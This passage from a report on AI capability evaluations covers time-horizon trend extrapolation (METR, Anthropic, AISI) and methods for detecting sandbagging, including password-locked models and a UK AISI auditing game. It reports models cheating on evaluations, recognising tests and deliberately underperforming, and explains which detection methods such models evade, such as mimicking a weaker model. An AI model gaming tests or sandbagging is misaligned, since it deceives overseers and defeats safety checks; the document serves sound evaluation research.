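4. They compare the required gain with what elicitation has added in similar cases, and with the progress they expect over the period their finding has to cover.

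For time horizons, the third step is:

required gain in doublings = log₂(threshold ÷ measured horizon)

Multiplying the result by the doubling time gives the number of months in which new models would normally cover the distance.

The first step involves some judgment about the shape of the trend. METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because it is very hard to tell from the early part of such a curve where growth would level off. The trend can also rest on very few models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits a METR-style doubling time to a set of maths puzzles using seven data points, and treats the result as a descriptive statistic, not a stable law of progress.

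Past speed may also be a poor guide because the scale is uneven, as Nguyen and Fithian found. Models may have moved quickly through its easier stretches without improving much.

### Three meanings of "off-trend"

"Off-trend" can describe the gain a model still needs or the score it already has, and a score can be off in either direction.

| What is off-trend | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
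| The required gain is far larger than elicitation or new models usually deliver in the period | More elicitation is unlikely to change the verdict | Stop, if the baseline is sound |
| The score is well below the trend | Under-elicitation, or a smaller and cheaper model | Look for bugs, refusals and an unsuitable scaffold |
| The score is well above the trend | Cheating, leaked answers or a real break in the trend | Read the transcripts and try unpublished tasks. If the score stands, stop relying on the old trend |

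When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, it estimated a time horizon of under an hour, though the model's predecessor, GPT-5, had reached 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's main tests. A team that had tried only Codex would have had good reason to suspect that the scaffold was lowering the score. Faulty test software can also lower scores. Anthropic found a bug that limited models with a million-token context window to 200,000 tokens, and reran its tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

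Developers sometimes find a low score reassuring. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the test report published with the model), Anthropic (2026) argued that the model did not advance capabilities beyond Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had already assessed. This shortcut is reasonable if the company elicited both models equally well. If its scaffold suited only the older model, the newer one could look weaker than it is.

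Evaluators should check high scores for cheating. Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat on Anthropic's research tasks. When tested on how much it could speed up a training program, it moved the computation outside the timed section. On a forecasting task, it found the grader's data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the runs that failed its checks, and people reviewed all the highest-scoring runs.

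Evaluators should check on-trend scores for cheating too, because cheating can raise a weak score to the trend line. If a high score passes the checks, they can see whether the jump also appears on tests other people built. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* did this for Anthropic's claims about hacking. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of how well a model builds working attacks, into one index, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill.

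### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the clearest public example of the whole procedure. It built on METR's August 2025 assessment of GPT-5, which found that further "incremental development" of similar models was very unlikely to automate AI research or let a model keep itself running independently of humans. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), a review of GPT-5's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

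METR had defined incremental development as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's architecture or the resources available to it. It later recognised that this was circular, because it amounted to predicting that future models would be safe as long as they were not much more capable. In November, METR instead asked what OpenAI might build in the next six months, barring a breakthrough in algorithms or an exceptional increase in computing power.

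METR first checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on-trend. Its horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month doubling trends, and within the 95% range of both. This is a weak test, because the uncertainty range for the model's horizon spans more than two doublings. Errors that all models share matter less, though, when METR compares one model with another. The horizon was 1.2 times GPT-5's after about three months, when even the slower trend predicts about 1.35 times, but one pair of models is too little to show a slowdown.

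METR then projected the trend forward:

1. It used a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and repeats the calculation on each sample. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. It began each projection 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI had already been using a similarly capable model internally.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, so that only one in forty was higher.

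This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. For comparison, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes that doubles every four months reaches about nine hours in seven months, roughly the time from the earlier starting date to April. METR's figure is higher because it combines fast growth with a high starting point. METR believed most other ways of extrapolating the data would stay below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its bound.

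METR chose the 60-day shift before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. It says confidential information it received afterward justifies the 20-hour bound. Readers can't check this claim, and METR did not independently verify OpenAI's statements.

### Why METR considered 20 hours safe

A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than half the time on software tasks that take an expert longer than 20 hours. METR's examples include rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it and writing an efficient solver for a complicated form of noughts and crosses. METR expected the horizon at 80% success to be about a quarter as long, or about five hours, so the model would fail more than one time in five on day-long tasks.

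METR argued that such a model could not speed up AI research more than tenfold. If reading and correcting the model's code takes people more than a tenth of the time they would have needed to write it themselves, the work cannot go ten times faster. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require a model that needs almost no supervision. A model trying to survive on its own would need to reliably handle far more complex operations while police and fraud-prevention teams tried to stop it.

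METR also tested the model on two tasks that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: building a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and building a text-based adventure game. The final model made two attempts at each and an earlier version made three. All ten failed, though one attempt at the stargazing program got notably further than GPT-5 had. If a model had an even chance of succeeding at one of these tasks and its attempts were independent, it would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time. Two tasks are a tiny sample, but the results are useful because they don't depend on extrapolation.

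### How much room the measurement leaves

METR recalculated the horizon under assumptions more favourable to the model. It removed seven tasks that it judged to be ambiguous or to require something the agent didn't have. It also considered the effect of counting cheating as success. An automated monitor had flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and reviewers confirmed 14, which METR had scored as failures.

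The horizons in this table are METR's. The other columns are simple arithmetic on them and do not appear in its report.

| Treatment of the data | Horizon | Gain needed to reach 20 hours | Doublings | Months at a 4-month doubling time | Months at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2h 42m | 7.4-fold | 2.9 | 12 | 20 |
| Top of the main range | 5h 50m | 3.4-fold | 1.8 | 7 | 12 |
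| Broken tasks removed | 3h 28m | 5.8-fold | 2.5 | 10 | 18 |
| Broken tasks removed and cheating counted as success | 5h 15m | 3.8-fold | 1.9 | 8 | 14 |
| Top of the range for that estimate | 17h 24m | 1.15-fold | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the broken tasks raises the horizon 1.3-fold, far short of the 7.4-fold increase needed. Counting cheating as well raises it 1.9-fold, to 5 hours 15 minutes, and leaves about two doublings. METR called this result "still far from concerning". That is fair for the model it tested, but much less so for the next six months. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would grow to about 15 hours in half a year, leaving a margin of less than half a doubling for anything METR missed.

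At the top of that range, almost no margin remains, and METR's six-month bound would fail within about a month. Getting to the top of the range requires several pessimistic assumptions at once. METR considered the cheating unambiguous, and it looked for broken tasks only among failed runs, so removing those tasks could only improve the model's results. Still, the choice of whether to count 14 runs as successes had a larger effect than many scaffold changes.

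METR also considered whether its tasks were hard enough to reveal a very capable model. It constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best result of any model on every task. This agent's horizon was about ten hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the broken tasks. METR therefore could not have measured a 20-hour horizon with confidence. But a model with a 20-hour horizon should have scored far above 2 hours 42 minutes, so the tests could still provide evidence against a horizon that long.

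### Can elicitation gain as much as a new model?

METR's projection is about models that OpenAI had not yet built, while the decision to stop eliciting concerns an existing model. The projection puts an upper limit on what elicitation could add to that model only if elicitation adds less capability than new models do over the same period. This seems plausible because new models benefit from more training compute and better training methods as well as better scaffolds, although a single change of scaffold can bring its whole gain at once.

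The elicitation gains described earlier were in odds of success, and the curve behind the time horizon lets us compare them with the required gain. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of about 30 minutes at 80% success and 2 hours 42 minutes at 50%. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 80% and 1 to 1 at 50%, so on this model's curve a fourfold change in the odds corresponds to a 5.4-fold change in task length.

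On that basis, the average gain in the earlier comparison, 1.5 doublings of the odds, would raise the model's horizon to about nine and a half hours. A nearly fivefold rise in the odds, as on CORE-Bench, would raise it to about 19 hours. This rough estimate assumes that the odds would rise by the same factor on short and long tasks. Even so, a single researcher using another scaffold achieved a gain about as large as one that would take new models nearly a year at the faster rate.

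The case for stopping therefore depends on both the trend and METR's elicitation work. METR had tried two other scaffolds and a large token budget, and OpenAI said it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools it knew would drastically improve the results. These efforts make a CORE-Bench-sized gain much less likely, but Kapoor's team had also tried two scaffolds. METR was also working quickly. It learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the model version it was testing, collected its main results again, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

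The opposite mistake is to project future models along the trend, which already includes some gains from better scaffolds, and then add a full allowance for elicitation. Evaluators still need an allowance for existing methods that they did not try, but they shouldn't add another to such a projection for methods that people will invent in the meantime. Counting those gains twice is the safer mistake, but it can wrongly put a model over the threshold.

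### When every score is too low

An on-trend score is weak evidence of a small elicitation gap if evaluators have under-elicited every model by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, that would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope. If METR's measured horizons were all a quarter of what the models could reach, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would still be on-trend, but its real horizon would be 10 hours 48 minutes, less than one doubling short of 20 hours.

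METR's broken tasks caused a mild case of such a shared error. Removing them raised the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by the same 28%. METR took this as a sign that it was not underestimating the new model relative to the old one. But the equal increase also means that comparing the two models would not have revealed the problem.

A gap that grows from one model to the next is worse because it also makes the trend look slower than it is. Small token budgets had this effect in AISI's hacking tests.

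More scores from the same set-up won't reveal a shared gap. Evaluators need evidence of how good the models are in absolute terms, such as a second team's best effort, fine-tuning, or results from a very different scaffold. Widespread use is also informative. By November 2025, people had been using GPT-5 with their own scaffolds for three months. If it had been four times as capable as METR's tests showed, somebody would probably have noticed. METR drew on experience with earlier systems when it judged how capable their successors might be. Such experience is reassuring about older models, but for a new one evaluators have to assume that the gap hasn't grown.

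### From a benchmark to real harm

A correct horizon is useful only if the threshold corresponds to a real danger. METR treats its horizons as rough upper bounds on practical ability, because agents rarely do as well in real settings as on tests. Models that solved hour-long coding tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a party.

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 supports this. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. When METR gave a small set of the same tasks to an AI agent, its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

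Those results are from early-2025 models, and the gap between tests and practice may have shrunk since. In 2026, Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview, and their average estimate was that it made them about four times as productive. The survey is weak evidence of the real effect, because the developers in METR's trial had also thought they were working faster, but it is still a reason not to assume that the early-2025 results apply to later models.

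The 20-hour bound covers only the two dangers that METR considered. METR did not assess misuse, weapons or persuasion, and it set aside the possibility that a model could sabotage work inside an AI company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the broader point that criteria based on capability are a poor fit for risks that a model's performance does not reveal. Showing that a model is three doublings short of a threshold doesn't help with those risks.

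### Trends in companies' own assessments

METR has continued to use this kind of argument. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists extrapolation among the evidence for its planned risk assessments of whole companies. The report also notes that the original time-horizon tasks mostly take people eight hours or less, so METR is building longer ones.

In a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind says it may run its early-warning tests more often, or change the score that triggers an alert, if the rate of progress suggests its safety buffer is no longer adequate. The company does not commit to doing either.

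For automated AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes defining the threshold as an increase in the rate of progress, and describes this as consistent with thresholds companies have already proposed. A break in the trend would then be both evidence that a model has crossed the threshold and a reason to recheck its score. Anthropic has such a threshold, which its models can cross by dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, for reasons related to the automation of research.

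To measure the pace, Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The method puts each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company takes the best-scoring configuration of each model, keeps only models that advanced its own frontier, and fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the ratio is close to one, Anthropic can be reasonably sure that AI has not accelerated its progress.

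A constant elicitation gap is much less of a problem here than in METR's argument. If Anthropic under-elicits all its models by the same number of points, both lines move down together and the ratio stays the same, so only a gap that grows or shrinks distorts it.

Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was above the trend. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which earlier model Anthropic used to divide the two periods, so the index could no longer rule out a doubling. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the acceleration:

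- Staff who worked on the advances it could identify said that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The ratio reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, and so the contribution of earlier models at most.
- By Anthropic's estimate, the fourfold gain in productivity made overall progress less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power. Doubling the pace this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.
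- Early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself shrank when staff looked into them.

Anthropic considers the interviews its most direct evidence, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check because the details of the advances are secret.

The blog post *Over eight months of progress in two* asked whether the jump was temporary or the start of a faster trend. A comment on the post quotes Anthropic's later figures, which put the old trend at about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. An evaluator who had allowed only for on-trend progress would have underestimated the model by that much.

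Later models suggest a single jump. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the old trend. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was above it, at about the same level as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 found a similar margin and concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the whole line upward without making later progress faster. The index is too imprecise to settle this, because the range for Mythos 5.1, 158.2 to 169.0, covers more than nine months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic also says that its other indicators lag, so they would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration.

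### When models have passed the tests

Comparing the required gain with a trend works only while there is still a gain to measure. Anthropic used to count its models' results on automated research tasks as evidence that they fell short of the threshold. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had exceeded the top human results on all of these tasks, and Anthropic stopped doing so. Its main argument became that staff who used the models every day did not find them close to replacing its researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

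Anthropic acknowledges that the basis for this judgment is hard to show to outsiders. The judgment also depends on elicitation. In a survey about Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, but it did not do so. It did not believe that better elicitation would generally fix the model's main weaknesses, such as giving wrong answers with confidence, but it doesn't report testing this with three months of scaffold work.

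Anthropic has since built a harder test, CoBench, in which a model must find the causes of problems that the company's engineers once solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Evaluators can therefore again measure how far a model is from the threshold, though Anthropic noticed that Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations than Opus 5 for the same token budget, which it doubted had much effect on the score.

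METR assessed Mythos 5.1 separately over ten business days. It ran a few tests of its own and used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. The model did so well in a contest to train a small language model quickly that METR considered the result consistent with an above-trend increase in some skills relevant to AI research. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual reasoning. METR tentatively concluded that the model's strengths were not enough to automate AI research fully or accelerate it drastically.

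## Checking whether the model is holding back

Comparing a model's score with the trend assumes that the model tried. If a model can recognise a dangerous-capability test and deliberately fail it, its elicitation curve may be flat because extra tokens don't help a model that is failing on purpose. The other evidence for stopping is also weaker, because a sandbagging model could deliberately fail with ten different scaffolds.

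Researchers have so far seen sandbagging mostly in the laboratory. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but AISI had no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously. This is only moderately reassuring, because a successful attempt would look like an ordinary low score.

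### Three reasons a capability stays hidden

Ordinary under-elicitation can happen without anyone intending it. For example, early research found that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. If an evaluator's prompt had a similar effect, the model would get a low score, and the evaluator could fix the problem with a better prompt.

Developers can also suppress a capability openly, for example by training a model to refuse questions about pathogens, or secretly, to get past an auditor, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from testers. They can also do it by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a shallow attempt to make a model "unlearn" something dangerous may leave the knowledge in place and teach the model to underperform on tests of it.

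In sandbagging, the model itself underperforms on purpose. To do this selectively, it has to recognise the tests that matter and fail them convincingly.

All three produce the same low score, but they call for different responses. Better prompts and tools deal with the first, and a version of the model without the suppression deals with the second. Neither reliably deals with the third, because the model can keep failing with the new prompt.

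### Can models recognise a test?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. It reports the results as AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of the three big developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

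Measuring how well a model can spot a test takes elicitation too. Using the same questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with choosing the best questions for each. The method also assumes that models answer honestly. And a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or change its behavior when it does.

Developers often measure how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treat such measurements as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this with results from *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained on six models, one for each, all distinguished test prompts from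 real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

Evidence on whether test awareness changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing test-related reasoning changed how often models took covert actions, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Evaluators should assume that a current model can often recognise their tests, but recognition alone is weak evidence that the model failed a test on purpose.

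### Elicitation methods with a known answer

When evaluators test an ordinary model, they never learn the highest score it could have reached, so they can't measure how far short they fell. Researchers can measure this gap with a *password-locked model*, which they train to do its best when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then try to recover the full performance without the password and compare the result with the model's score when it is given the password.

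*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to hide their ability unless the prompt contains a password. It covers programming, maths, finding faults in code, and multiple-choice questions. In the programming test, a 7-billion-parameter model without the password gave answers like those of a poor 1-billion-parameter model.

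Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information. Fine-tuning on one subject the researchers had locked usually unlocked the others, even those with different passwords, but fine-tuning on a subject they hadn't locked helped little.

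Two of the failures matter for deciding when to stop. In the first, the demonstrations were poor because they came from a weaker model, and performance levelled off below the true ceiling however many the researchers used. An evaluator could mistake that plateau for the model's limit. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this problem weakens evaluations like the one Anthropic ran on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

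The second came from reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the ones that succeed. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, where the locked model sometimes got an answer right by itself. It did worse in maths, because the locked model was imitating the 1-billion-parameter model, which was so bad at the subject that there were few correct answers to reinforce. Evaluators could face both problems at once on a dangerous task that no human can demonstrate and the model never appears to solve.

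These locks may also have been too easy to break. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that unlocking a model is weak evidence that a method works if the lock is trivial to break. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. That is still not much data, but sandbagging that arises naturally might depend on context in much more complicated ways than a password lock does.

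*The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) used a stronger lock called *circuit-breaking*, which trains both the model's internal activity and its answers to differ when the password is absent (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026). Only fine-tuning recovered the code-writing ability of the model locked this way. Steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, failed even on the multiple-choice questions, where prompting worked. Combining techniques seemed to help, but *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the necessary access.

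### UK AISI's auditing game

Unlike Greenblatt and colleagues, who knew which models they had locked, evaluators have to work out whether a model is holding back, and they have to avoid accusing honest models. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, tested how well people can do this with a game between two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they saw a password. The other three were honest, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages while reasoning. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were holding back.

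In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the probability the blue team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
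| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two, whereas tossing a coin would have averaged two and a half. After phase one, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The team's probabilities are probably exaggerated, because winning required giving a sandbagger at least 90% and an honest model at most 50%.

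Transcripts failed because Cedar imitated a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked ordinary. Prompting failed because it raised honest models' scores by similar amounts. Probes correctly pointed to deception in Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to the harmless habits, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Fine-tuning on one correct example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, and the researchers confirmed that result only afterwards. The same training raised honest models' scores too, by ten percentage points for Baobab on a set of hard science questions. It raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. A large rise after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of sandbagging.

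This ambiguity matters less for deciding when to stop than for the developer's other decisions about the model. If a model crosses the threshold after fine-tuning, the developer has to act whether the model was sandbagging or the evaluators had elicited it badly, unless the model just memorised the example. The honest models, for instance, became almost perfect at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. The cause matters for other decisions because, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes, sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour.

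Kinds of training that took less effort did not work as well. Fine-tuning on a different test helped with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not with Oak. Training the models not to refuse requests did not raise either sandbagger's score. A helpful-only version of a model may therefore still sandbag, which is a problem for outside evaluators who can't fine-tune it. Fine-tuning on the test itself also has limits, because it is hard to write a perfect demonstration for a messy, open-ended task.

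Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from ten models across a trial and the final game, with a single blue team. In one respect, detection may also have been harder in the game than in real life. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it in writing, whereas a model that decides by itself to sandbag might have to.

### Other ways to detect sandbagging

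*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives detection rates for a statistical check borrowed from exam research. The check looks for odd patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. The researchers set it so that it would also flag 10% of 171 ordinary models.

| How the model underperformed | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| On selected questions | 28 of 31 |
| Only when a trigger was present | 29 of 30 |
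| Uniformly | 11 of 31 |

These runs used a benchmark of harmful requests, so the rates may not carry over to capability tests. The weakness probably does carry over, because a model that lowers all its results evenly looks much like a weaker model. Cedar got past the blue team in a similar way.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that adding random noise to a sandbagging model's parameters could raise its score, and called this a reliable signal of sandbagging. After their game, Taylor and colleagues tried a related method that adds noise to the models' internal activity, but the results were ambiguous. They suspect the method may also detect ordinary under-elicitation.

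Asking the model whether it is sandbagging takes even less effort, but some honest models wrongly say yes. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models, including Cedar and Oak. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the ordinary model that the red team had used to build both, wrongly answered yes to three, including whether it had been trained to imitate a weaker model. A smaller Llama model got six wrong, while three other ordinary models made no mistakes. Because ordinary models vary this much, evaluators would need to know how an honest model of the same family answers before treating a confession as evidence of sandbagging.

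### Reading the model's reasoning

METR checked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for sandbagging mainly by reading its written reasoning. It expected that such a model could easily tell a METR task was a test. OpenAI gave it access to the reasoning, and METR examined 81 transcripts from two versions of the model:

- 31 were attempts at AI research tasks.
- 20 came from tests of how well a model can plan to subvert oversight.
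- 30 came from invented scenarios in which a model could let somebody die, blackmail someone or leak information.

People read all 30 transcripts from the invented scenarios. A monitor based on GPT-5 searched the other 51 for signs of sandbagging and flagged seven. People read those seven and found that all were false alarms. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

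A search this small could easily miss something rare. If the model had written about sandbagging in 10% of its research attempts, the monitor, with its 79% catch rate, would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one case in 31 attempts. At 2%, the chance would have been only 39%. METR drew no confident conclusion from the sample. It also did not search the reasoning from all the runs behind its time-horizon estimate, though it hopes to do so in future.

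Searching transcripts for signs of sandbagging is useful only if a sandbagging model writes down what it is doing. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) induced models to sandbag, and their written reasoning nearly always revealed the decision. A model that came to sandbag some other way might reveal it less often. METR's transcripts contained some odd language, such as a reference to "code illusions", but none of it pointed to sandbagging.

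METR asked OpenAI how it had trained the model. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The second point matters because a model penalised for writing down misaligned reasoning might learn to leave it out. METR's assessment assumed both statements were true without verifying them. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

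### Is an on-trend score evidence against sandbagging?

METR gave more weight to the fact that the model's score roughly matched expectations based on earlier models, other benchmarks and OpenAI's forecast. A model that was deliberately failing would probably have scored lower.

How much an on-trend score should reassure evaluators depends on how a sandbagging model would behave. Suppose evaluators start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging. An honest model scores on trend 80% of the time, and a sandbagging model that fails tasks carelessly does so 20% of the time. An on-trend score then lowers the chance of sandbagging to about 3%. But if a sandbagging model aims for the expected score and hits it 80% of the time, the score is no evidence either way and the chance stays at 10%.

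Cedar shows that a strong model can perform like a specific weaker one when trained to. Doing so unaided would be much harder, because the model would have to know what score people expect, judge which tasks a weaker model would fail, and keep this up over hundreds of separate runs. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was too unreliable for sophisticated deception. Using the model's own low scores to show this would have been circular, so METR relied largely on projections from earlier models. Those projections only help if the earlier models were not holding back. If they had all held back by the same factor, a new model could do the same and still fit the trend, as with any elicitation gap that all models share.

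An independent forecast is better evidence. OpenAI told METR that the measured capabilities were consistent with the growth in effective training compute. Hidden capability would overturn METR's verdict only if it amounted to nearly three doublings of the model's time horizon. If OpenAI's forecast was right, a hidden capability of that size was unlikely, regardless of the model's score. Results on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified also suggested that the model wasn't holding back that much. METR thinks OpenAI probably trained the model directly on similar tasks, which would tend to stop it from deliberately failing them. Such training would do less to correct a model that held back only on rare, dangerous tasks.

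Relying on such expectations can also make an honest model look suspicious, as happened with Yew. Yew was a copy of a small, honest model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team already had the original for comparison, but it expected a model of Yew's size to do better and found its failures suspicious.

Forecasts also miss real jumps in capability, so a model that hides one can still score as predicted. If Claude Mythos Preview had hidden its five-month lead over Anthropic's old trend, its score would have matched that trend exactly.

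## What to do when the margin is thin or the trend breaks

The argument for stopping can fail even when the model is doing its best. If the threshold is only a doubling away, a better scaffold or a few months of new models could close the gap. If new models stop following the trend, evaluators no longer know how much progress to expect, so they can't tell whether three doublings is a safe distance. Evaluators faced both problems in the first half of 2026, when the best models reached the limit of what METR's and AISI's tests could measure.

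### How METR's projection turned out

In November 2025, METR projected that in the worst case OpenAI would have a model with a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR cautioned that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

METR has since changed both its tasks and its calculations, which makes the projection harder to check. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks in January, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose by only 11%. In March, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had overstated strong models' horizons, which cut recent horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Depending on which of these adjustments apply, the old worst case corresponds to between 12 and 21 hours on the current scale.

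OpenAI's models scored well below that. In February, before the correction, METR put GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex at about six and a half hours each. It added GPT-5.4 in April. Smith's article *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, which is labelled as AI-generated, gives that model's score as 5.7 hours. These scores only weakly support METR's method, because METR had set its worst case high enough that only one projection in forty exceeded it.

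The most informative model, GPT-5.5, is also among those METR listed without a time horizon. AISI found it far above the trend on hacking tasks. OpenAI released it on 23 April 2026, so the company probably had it, or something close to it, within the period METR was trying to cover.

Evaluators also can't use a projection for one company's models to anticipate another's. In May, METR published a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This did not refute METR's projection, which covered only OpenAI. But 16 hours is a third of a doubling below the 20 hours that METR had considered safe, or five to six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time. Much of the range is also above 20 hours, so an evaluator could not have cleared the model on its time horizon alone.

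### AISI's revised doubling times

AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The table shows how long four doublings would take at each rate, and at METR's rates for software tasks.

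| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to cover four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 32 months |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 19 months |
| METR, software, models since 2019 | 196 days | 26 months |
| METR, software, models since 2023 | 131 days | 17 months |
| METR, software, models since 2024 | 89 days | 12 months |

AISI's revision moved the expected crossing from July 2028 to June 2027 for a model that was four doublings short of a threshold in November 2025. A developer that had planned its safeguards around the July 2028 date would have had about 13 months less to prepare them than it expected.

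Part of the difference between METR's rates comes from its choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days for the trend since 2023 and 109 days for the trend since 2024. Two versions of GPT-4 scored lower on the new suite and newer models scored higher, which made the trend line steeper.

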